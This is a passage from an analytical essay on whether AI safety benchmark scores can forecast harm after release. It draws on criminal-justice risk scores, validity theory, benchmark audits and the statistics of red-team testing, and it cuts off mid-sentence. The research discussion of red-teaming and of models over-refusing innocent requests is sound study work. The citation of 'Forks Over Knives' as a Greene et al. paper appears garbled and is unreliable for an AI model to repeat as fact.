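- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people not flagged among those who do reoffend.

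In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the court correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same PPV and FNR in two groups but the groups reoffend at different rates (p), the

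 share of non-reoffenders it flags (FPR) must differ too. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,200 people, 60% of flagged people in each group reoffend (PPV = 0.6) and the score misses 35% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.35).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, flagged | 390 | 312 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, flagged | 260 | 208 |
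| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A person who would not reoffend is 50% more likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable if a high score was to mean the same for both groups.

A court could require equal error rates instead. If the false positive rate were 29% in both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 35%, 69% of flagged people in the first group and 60% in the second would reoffend. A judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race, or treat some people as riskier than they are.

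Even with better records, someone would still have to choose between equalising the meaning of a flag and equalising the chance that a harmless person gets one. Suppose that clerks corrected every mistyped conviction and wrong date of birth, and that the score improved so much that PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1. The false positive rates would then be 10% and 7%. The much smaller gap would be a worthwhile improvement, but it would disappear only if the forecasts became perfect or the base rates became equal. Corrections can also change the base rates, which depend on recorded rearrests and not on crimes.

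That depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If the penalties are ten months apart, the gap in the table means that people in the first group who would not reoffend serve about 1.4 months more on average than those in the second. If flagged people instead got help finding work, the same gap would mean less help for people in the second group who would not reoffend. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

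The identity holds for any yes-or-no flag, including a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. A larger share of biologists' requests than schoolteachers' may well be dangerous. If a block is equally likely to be right for both professions, and the filter misses the same share of dangerous requests from each, it will block a larger share of the biologists' harmless requests. The company that runs the chatbot has to decide whether that is acceptable.

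### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The best-known legal test of COMPAS began with a 2013 drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge, who had a COMPAS report rating Loomis high-risk, sentenced him to six years in prison.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his rights to due process and to an individualised sentence. The formula was secret, so he could not examine it, and it described people who resembled him rather than Loomis himself. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) places his argument in a long line of doubts about prediction in court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, noting that he could check the answers used to calculate the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

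The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consult it when deciding whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Any report containing a score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need regular checking.

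The court wanted the score to inform the decision without replacing it, but that is hard to enforce. Letting low scores keep some offenders out of prison also means that high scores help send others there. A judge who has seen the score can nearly always find independent reasons for a sentence, and those reasons don't show whether the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Utah trial could detect the influence of scores across thousands of cases because some judges' files lacked them, but there is no such comparison for a single defendant.

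An AI company that describes its benchmark scores as one input among many is in a similar position. Unless someone writes down a provisional decision before seeing the scores, outsiders have little evidence of whether the other inputs mattered.

### Punishing people for what they may do

Some critics would object to risk scores in sentencing even if the forecasts were perfect. Retributivists hold that punishment should be proportional to the wrong a person has done. Greene and colleagues explain that, for retributivists, a person must break the law, and not merely be at risk of doing so, before losing the right to determine their own future. On this view, adding a year to a sentence because of a forecast punishes someone for a crime that hasn't happened.

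People who justify punishment by its consequences are more comfortable with forecasts, because any fact that predicts crime is relevant if the aim is to prevent it. Greene and colleagues cite two statisticians who would accept shoe size as an input if it helped, whether or not anyone knew why. Consequentialists also tend to accept imprisoning more harmless offenders in return for fewer crimes by dangerous ones. Retributivists do not justify punishment by its consequences, so a score's accuracy alone gives them no reason to use it.

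Slobogin (2021), a defender of risk assessment, proposes a compromise. Each offence would carry a range of sentences based on how much punishment it deserves, and expert parole boards would use risk instruments to decide how long each person serves within that range. The federal parole grid was similar, because the seriousness of the offence limited how much difference the Salient Factor Score could make. The compromise rules out the worst case, a long sentence for a trivial offence by a risky person. But two people who committed the same offence can still serve different terms because of a forecast, and a narrow range limits how much the forecast can affect the time served.

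The compromise is hardest to apply to young people. Their age counts as a reason for a sentence near the top of the range because it raises their estimated risk, but also as a reason for one near the bottom because it makes them less blameworthy. Which reason should prevail cannot be settled by evidence about reoffending.

Bail is different because a defendant awaiting trial is presumed innocent and so deserves no punishment. The official purpose of holding someone is to prevent flight or a new crime, which seems to require a forecast. The objection there is to jailing legally innocent people for what they might do, and it applies equally to a judge who forecasts by intuition.

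No one wrongs an AI model by declining to release it, so desert has no direct counterpart in release decisions. But the retributivist's point about relevance doesn't depend on punishment, since a forecast can be accurate without being about what should decide the matter.

### Objections to deciding by prediction

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan extended the criticism well beyond courts in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" to mean making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what they will do, as in bail, hiring, lending and child protection. Developers defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her colleagues argue that recurring flaws undercut these claims, and that developers should have to answer each objection before anyone treats a system as legitimate.

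Several of the flaws concern the forecast. Developers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they use a stand-in. They also train a system on one population and apply it to another. Liu and colleagues, whose co-authors include all four critics, give the example of a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside tests it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all hospital patients. Some social outcomes may also be hard to predict, however much data developers have.

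The remaining objections would apply even to a fairly accurate system. A good forecast need not lead to a good decision, because the decision itself affects what happens. Adjusting the algorithm can't remove disparities that come from society. People who receive a bad score often have no useful way to contest it, and giving them one would use up much of the money that automation was meant to save. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score without becoming less of a risk.

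One reply to these criticisms is that judges are no better. Their decisions vary from one courtroom to the next, a problem the statistician Francis Galton raised in 1895, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges react to noise. Critics who dispute that scores are better cite a study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* questions how widely that result applies. Dressel and Farid gave people a few clearly presented facts, told them after each answer whether they had been right, and used cases in which nearly half the defendants reoffended. Under conditions closer to a courtroom's, statistical models outperformed people by a wider margin.

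Scores can also differ between tools. In a case that reached the Supreme Court of Iowa, one instrument classed a man named Gordon as high-risk for another sexual offence and a different instrument classed him as average. Greene and colleagues call this predictive inconsistency, meaning that equally defensible choices by the designers lead to different scores for the same person. More than 200 risk tools are in use around the world, so there are many opportunities for this to happen. Each tool would give Gordon the same score if it were run again, but somebody still had to choose which tool to use. Greene and colleagues recommend that designers record the reasonable alternatives at each step and report how much a person's score varies across them.

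The reply about judges is a good answer to anyone who wants to return to unaided judgement, but it doesn't show that a score should decide, because there are other options. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations without a predictive model often sort people by published categories of need or priority. A legislature could similarly require the release of everyone charged with certain offences unless a prosecutor shows good cause to detain them. Such a rule would be as consistent as a score, anyone could read it, and legislators would have to defend it as a rule about how to treat people.

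### Forecasting the effect of each action

The objection about interventions has the clearest technical answer. An ordinary risk score forecasts what a defendant will do if the judge releases them without cash bail, but not what bail would change. Imai and colleagues propose replacing it with a "triage score", which covers the outcome under every action the judge could take.

Suppose Adams and Baker each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail, and cash bail would cut Adams's chance to 10% but leave Baker's unchanged. They have the same risk score, but bail would prevent crime only in Adams's case. For a third defendant, bail could raise the chance of rearrest. Laufer finds signs of something similar in Philadelphia court records, where imprisonment seemed to lead to more convictions later.

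With two actions and two outcomes, there are four types of defendant. A "safe" defendant would not be rearrested either way, and a "hopeless" one would be rearrested either way. A "preventable" case ends in rearrest only without bail, and a "backlash" case only with it. The proposal lets a judge weigh each type differently. For example, imposing bail on a safe defendant may count as worse than imposing bail that prevented a crime, even though neither defendant was rearrested. An ordinary risk score can't support that distinction because it groups safe defendants with backlash cases and preventable cases with hopeless ones.

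Nobody can observe the same arrest both with bail and without it, so no data set shows which type a particular person is. Imai and colleagues deal with this by requiring the total loss to be the sum of two amounts, one for what happened under the chosen action and one for what would have happened under the other, with no term for the combination of the two outcomes. Researchers then need to estimate only the average risk under each action separately, which they can do by comparing similar defendants whom judges treated differently.

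The cases being compared have to be similar in everything the judge knew. This is more believable than usual in Utah, because judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' written statements. But the comparison still depends on a statistical model capturing what mattered in the text.

Under this method, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how harmful the researchers assumed cash bail, a new crime and needless detention to be. When they treated bail as a greater harm, decisions made with the PSA came out ahead under a wider range of the other assumptions, as expected, since the PSA made judges more lenient. The paper leaves decision-makers to weigh these harms according to their values. The researchers have set out a framework but have not yet built a triage score for any court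 to use.

Benchmark scores for AI models have the same limitation as ordinary risk scores when developers test under only one set of conditions. Suppose two models fail equally often in testing, one mainly by helping malicious users and the other by giving ordinary users bad medical advice. Checking customers' identities might prevent most of the harm from the first model and almost none from the second. A developer choosing between full release, restricted release and delay would need a forecast for each option, but the failure rate can provide a forecast for at most one of them.

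## Whether a score measures what it is named for

According to premise 2, benchmark scores forecast harmful behaviour after release. That would be false if models behaved differently in public than in tests, or if the scores did not measure harmfulness. Psychologists have studied the second possibility since the 1950s, because their tests are also named for things nobody can observe directly, such as "intelligence" or "anxiety".

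### Construct validity and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named for. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of it in 1955. Nobody can check an anxiety test against anxiety itself, so they proposed working out what else should be true if the test does measure anxiety, and checking that. For example, scores should rise before an exam, and they should agree more closely with other anxiety tests than with vocabulary tests. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory of anxiety is wrong. This process can continue indefinitely. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that psychologists have been trying to improve intelligence tests for over a century.

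Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test alone. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures.

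Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is named for, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an insurer gives drivers a "carefulness score" based only on their age. If young drivers crash more often, the score forecasts crashes, but it doesn't measure carefulness, and a reckless sixty-year-old gets a high score. A written exam might measure knowledge of traffic law very well, but if nearly all drivers know the law and crash because they are tired, drunk or in a hurry, the exam has construct validity and almost no predictive validity for crashes.

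The insurer can set its prices by the carefulness score and do well. But a bus company could not use the score to find the most careful of twenty sixty-year-old applicants, because all twenty would have the same score.

### A good forecast of the wrong outcome

A misleading name can also hide a problem with the outcome. Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such program, which affected millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

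The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems used this to judge how ill the patient was. Black patients have less access to care, so the country spends less on them than on White patients. Correcting the resulting disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the program's accuracy would not have exposed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $7,000. Even if the program predicted both costs to the dollar, a health system that helped only patients with predicted costs above $10,000 would turn the second patient away.

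*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers built a version that forecast a mixture of costs and chronic conditions instead of cost alone. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, and Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Hospitals need cost forecasts to plan their budgets, but cost was a poor proxy for patients' health needs.

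Risk scores in criminal justice have a similar weakness, because courts have records of arrests and convictions but not of every crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding accurate information can make a score better at forecasting arrests but worse at forecasting crime.

To see how, suppose that people in two neighbourhoods commit four offences a year on average, with wide differences between individuals. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and for a quarter in the other. Take someone with k arrests last year who lives where a share p of offences leads to arrest. A standard statistical model of such counts gives

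expected offences next year = (2 + k)/(0.5 + p)

The 2 and the 0.5 describe how offending varies between people, and their ratio is the average of four. Multiplying the result by p gives the expected number of arrests. Two men with four arrests each then get these forecasts:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offences leading to arrest | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Expected offences next year | 6 | 8 |
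| Expected arrests next year | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two men have each been arrested four times, but one comes from a more heavily policed area. A score that includes the neighbourhood will correctly rate him as more likely to be arrested. But he is likely to commit fewer crimes than the other man, because it takes fewer offences to be arrested four times where the police are more active. A score that ignores the neighbourhood rates the men the same, which is less wrong about how much crime each will commit.

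Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving a fact out of a prediction if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more of the proxy, such as arrests, but less of the real outcome, such as crimes, or the reverse. If arrests differed from crimes only by random error, more information would generally help. Deciding which situation applies takes knowledge that the data don't contain. They had data on real rearrests for 25,918 felony cases in a large US county, but had to simulate reoffending.

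A safety score counts only the harmful replies that a marking system catches. If the system catches insults more reliably than subtly dangerous medical advice, a rude model can get a worse safety score than one that gives such advice.

### What benchmark designers check

Designers of AI benchmarks often don't check for problems of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. The researchers selected these from 46,114 articles, mostly from 2018 to 2024, first by keyword, then with a language model, and finally by hand. Twenty-nine specialists answered a fixed list of questions about the concept each article set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

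Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About 78% defined their concept, but almost half of the defined concepts, such as harmlessness, were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so some reported differences between models may be due to chance.

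Some of the failings are easy to miss. About 38% of the benchmarks reused material from human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models handle poorly. Another 21% or so required answers in a particular format, and a model can fail by getting the format wrong even when its answer is right.

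The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the concept being measured, test nothing else, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics, study the models' errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity. Studying errors would reveal the formatting problem, because the answers marked wrong would turn out to be correct but badly formatted.

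These figures describe what designers wrote in their articles, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued that it was. When two reviewers judged the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which matter a good deal in decisions about releasing a model.

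### Tests with the same name

A more direct check is to give many models several tests of the same concept and see whether the results agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If the refusal benchmarks all measure one tendency, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the ranking on, for example, tests of knowledge.

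Knowledge benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, as did reasoning benchmarks. But the rankings from knowledge benchmarks matched those from reasoning benchmarks just as well, so the two kinds may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks agreed less. The correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative, even when both benchmarks tested refusal, both tested bias or both tested detection of unsafe content. A model could therefore look safer than its rivals on one refusal benchmark and less safe on another.

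Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a company could improve its published bias result by making the model better at reasoning.

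In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as the judge. This predicted agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

The same method can also provide evidence that a benchmark measures what it is named for. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse innocent requests, agreed much more closely with scores on other tests of needless refusal than with scores on tests of ability. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse too many innocent ones, as designers of refusal tests had expected.

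Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks with weak agreement are badly made. Safe conduct depends on the task, the user and the standard applied, so two tests called "refusal" may each measure something real and different. If so, a developer that reports a single refusal score has to say which kind of refusal it means.

### The audit of HELM Safety

The same doubt applies within a single benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that averages five benchmarks into one number. They looked for "harmful refusal", their name for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. This is a good candidate for a single measurable tendency because developers deliberately train models to refuse such requests.

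Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure harmful refusal. The average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, so those three hardly distinguish between current models. Stewart and colleagues therefore concentrated on HarmBench, where the average was 67%. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items, made up of 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer text and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Two language models had marked each reply, which passed only if both gave it full marks.

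If refusal is one tendency, a single number for each model, combined with the properties of each item, should be enough to predict which items the model passes. If it is several tendencies, predictions should improve when each model gets several numbers. Stewart and colleagues compared the two using an extension of the standard model of test-taking:

P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aₖ(θₖ − bₖ))

As in the ordinary formula, θ is the model's strength, a the sharpness and b the item's difficulty, but each now has a separate value for every dimension k. The researchers fitted several versions to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%, across five different splits.

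The table gives average prediction error as log-loss, where lower is better. The last column converts this into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each version assigned to what the model did.

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
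| Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

One dimension is too few, but the data don't settle how many there are. Predictions were about equally good with three dimensions and with seven. When the researchers used a computer to find the dimensions without preset categories, any number from two to ten gave similar results.

Copyright explains much of the separation. Strength on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with strength on embedded ones, but at only 0.45 with strength on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

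Their other test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measures only refusal, models from the two developers with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any particular item. Examiners use the same check, called differential item functioning, to find questions on which equally able groups perform differently. The main version of the test flagged 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three types of request, it flagged one. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from averaging different behaviours together. But the groups are small, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate matching could also have hidden real differences.

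Two models can get the same overall score even though hardly anyone would consider them equally safe to release. Suppose one complies with 60 of the copyright requests, the other complies with 60 of the direct requests (on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybercrime), and both refuse everything else. Each passes 338 of the 398 items and scores 85%.

A score can combine different things and still be useful. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues cite it as a measure whose parts need not be correlated. But doctors chose those five signs for a purpose, whereas copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench score only because a quarter of the items are about copyright. Nobody has argued that copyright should carry that much weight in a release decision.

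The audit covers one version of HELM Safety and uses HELM's scoring, which differs from HarmBench's original method. Another refusal benchmark may well measure a single tendency.

### Using a score without a theory

One defence of scores is that they don't need to measure any concept. Burgess's count of favourable answers didn't measure anything in particular, yet it forecast parole violations about as well as psychiatrists did. On this view, a safety score is good if it predicts accurately, and it doesn't matter what it measures.

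Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out how far this defence goes. On its own, they argue, a benchmark score is at best a measurement of how well a model does on one task with one kind of data. Even to expect the same result on fresh data of that kind, one has to assume that developers did not use the test items to build the model, that the items are independent samples from one population, and that there are enough of them. Wider conclusions need further assumptions. The philosophers write this as

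M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference. The recommended procedure, which goes back to Messick, is to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition programs, does fairly well under this procedure. When a team rebuilt the test with new photographs, the programs did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Their order was also stable on several other collections of images. An ImageNet score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a program will make mistakes elsewhere, but it is a good guide to which of two programs is better, even though researchers have no precise definition of image classification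 in general.

This defence doesn't yet work for safety scores. It depends on rankings that stay the same from one benchmark to the next, and the refusal and bias rankings that Desai and colleagues compared often differed between benchmarks. Even a stable ranking could not show that a model is safe enough to release, though it could show that a new model is safer than the one it replaces, which is valuable if people already accept the old one.

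Freiesleben and Zezulka's weather forecasting example is closer to a release decision. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat a leading conventional system on several measures in a benchmark called WeatherBench. They argue that an electricity company should not adopt it on that basis alone. The scoring would have to reflect what different mistakes cost the company, and the test would have to resemble the conditions of use. But the standard measures penalise missed storms too lightly, and GraphCast doesn't provide the uncertainty estimates that energy planners need. The company could add its own measures to the benchmark, so the difficulty is practical rather than fundamental.

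Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes in teenagers' lives, including school grades and family hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result was 0.23. Some wondered whether life events are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this would follow only if the best models were close to the best possible and the survey had recorded everything relevant. A developer who concludes from a low score that a model can't help build a weapon must similarly assume that the testers brought out the model's full ability and tested every relevant way it could help.

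### Evidence that a safety score is valid

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, claims it will refuse to help members of the public make nerve agents, and offers a refusal score as evidence.

The developer would first have to define "help". Chemists could then check that the test requests cover the main ways of asking, including indirect and disguised ones, and re-mark a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the automatic markers miss dangerous replies more often when the wording is technical, the score partly reflects the markers' errors, just as a count of arrests partly reflects how the police work.

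The score should also agree with tests that other people built in a different format, and it should not simply follow the model's general ability. Nerve-agent requests need their own score unless analysis of individual items shows that models refuse them about as often as other dangerous requests. An average that includes requests for song lyrics would not support a claim about how a model handles nerve-agent requests.

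The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the trait it measures exists and changes in that trait cause changes in the scores. Psychologists can't make a person permanently more anxious to validate a questionnaire, but AI developers can train a copy of a model to refuse less. If the test measures refusal, the copy's score should fall. If the developers instead make a copy worse at chemistry without changing its willingness to help, the score should barely move. Stewart and colleagues did not test for causes, since they had already found more than one dimension.

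Finally, the developer would have to show that the scoring suits the decision, so that one complete recipe counts for more than ten vague hints. This evidence would apply only to the model and test as they were at the time, because later training on the test could make the score a worse measure of the model. Until someone compares the score with what models do in public use, it may be no more useful for forecasting than the exam on traffic law.

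## How well test results forecast behaviour after release

Evidence for Premise 2, that benchmark scores forecast harmful behaviour after release, must link models' scores to their later behaviour in public use. Few published studies do this, partly because the companies that run the models usually keep users' conversations private.

### The gap between tests and use

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. They describe two studies as evidence.

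In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer. They gave instructions to rewrite replies with empathy and closeness while keeping every factual detail the same. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. The researchers caught these errors with their own tests, so the study doesn't quite support the inference by Bengio and colleagues that some harms appear only in use. But it does show that models with similar benchmark scores can behave quite differently, which is a problem for anyone who has only the scores.

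The other study covered more than 300,000 medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Any model will fail sometimes, so this doesn't show that the scores were a poor guide. To judge that, we would need to know whether models with better scores gave fewer unsafe answers, and Bengio and colleagues don't say.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on 200 clinical questions under six conditions, including answering unaided, answering with good evidence and answering with conflicting evidence. The condition explained between 38% and 45% of the variation in results, depending on the measure, while model family explained between 8% and 17%. On these questions, how a hospital set up its model would matter more than which model family it chose. All six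 conditions were tests, and real use may vary more.

### What a clean test can prove

Even a test that resembles real use perfectly can miss rare failures. Suppose a model passes all n of its test conversations. If its true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

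AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that handles all of them safely could still have a failure rate as high as 3/520, or 0.58%, which is about 5,800 failures in a million conversations. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. If a model answered all 12,000 of AILuminate's prompts safely, the limit would be 250 in a million overall, but 3,000 in a million for any one of the benchmark's twelve hazards. The true rate could be much lower than these limits, or even zero.

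The bound is higher when the prompts resemble one another. Designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

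Forecasts also depend on what counts as a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number matters for release because users receive individual responses.

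### When one failure is worth more than a clean sheet

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how far a test result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a model: either it fails at rate p, or it fails at a lower rate, rp. Kaur usually sets r at one half, because developers most often claim to have cut failures by 50%. After n clean trials, one should multiply the odds of the higher rate by

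Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

To get this factor down to a chosen value τ, a developer needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Rarer failures therefore require proportionally more trials. Cutting the odds a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 921,028 if it is 1 in 100,000. The necessary reduction in the odds depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model.

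The same approach shows how much a single failure should count. Suppose someone thinks the two rates equally likely and then sees the results of 520 prompts. They should now give the higher rate these probabilities:

| Rates being compared | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

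A clean result is strong evidence that a model doesn't have a common failure. In the top row, even one failure suggests the lower rate, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts would fail about five times in 520. In the bottom row, one failure changes the estimate a good deal, while a clean result barely changes it. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is 0.133%. That rate falls as the benchmark grows, to about a tenth as high for a benchmark ten times as large.

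Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 items. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, finding no failures can't halve the odds that the higher failure rate is the true one when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

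Skilled attackers can provide some of the evidence that a model is safe. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also breaks 85% of safe models, a failed attack cuts the odds by only a third. To learn how often a team breaks unsafe models, a developer has to test the team on a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. An attack also counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on how the model answered the last.

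Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary, and the failure rates are assumed. The number of trials addresses only one of Kaur's three conditions for trusting a test. The test must also represent how people will use the model, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the exact prompts in the test. Without some link between test and use, even 3 million trials without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in public use.

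### From test prompts to real requests

Benchmark prompts don't look much like ordinary requests. Kaur measured how much wording the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench share with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether the imitation is accurate.

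Yu and colleagues found that most of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed are narrow. About 81% test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and 68% use isolated single exchanges. Only 34% specify which risks they cover and which they leave out.

Their correction for how often people make each kind of request matters a good deal for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column multiplies the share of requests the model did not refuse by how common they are:

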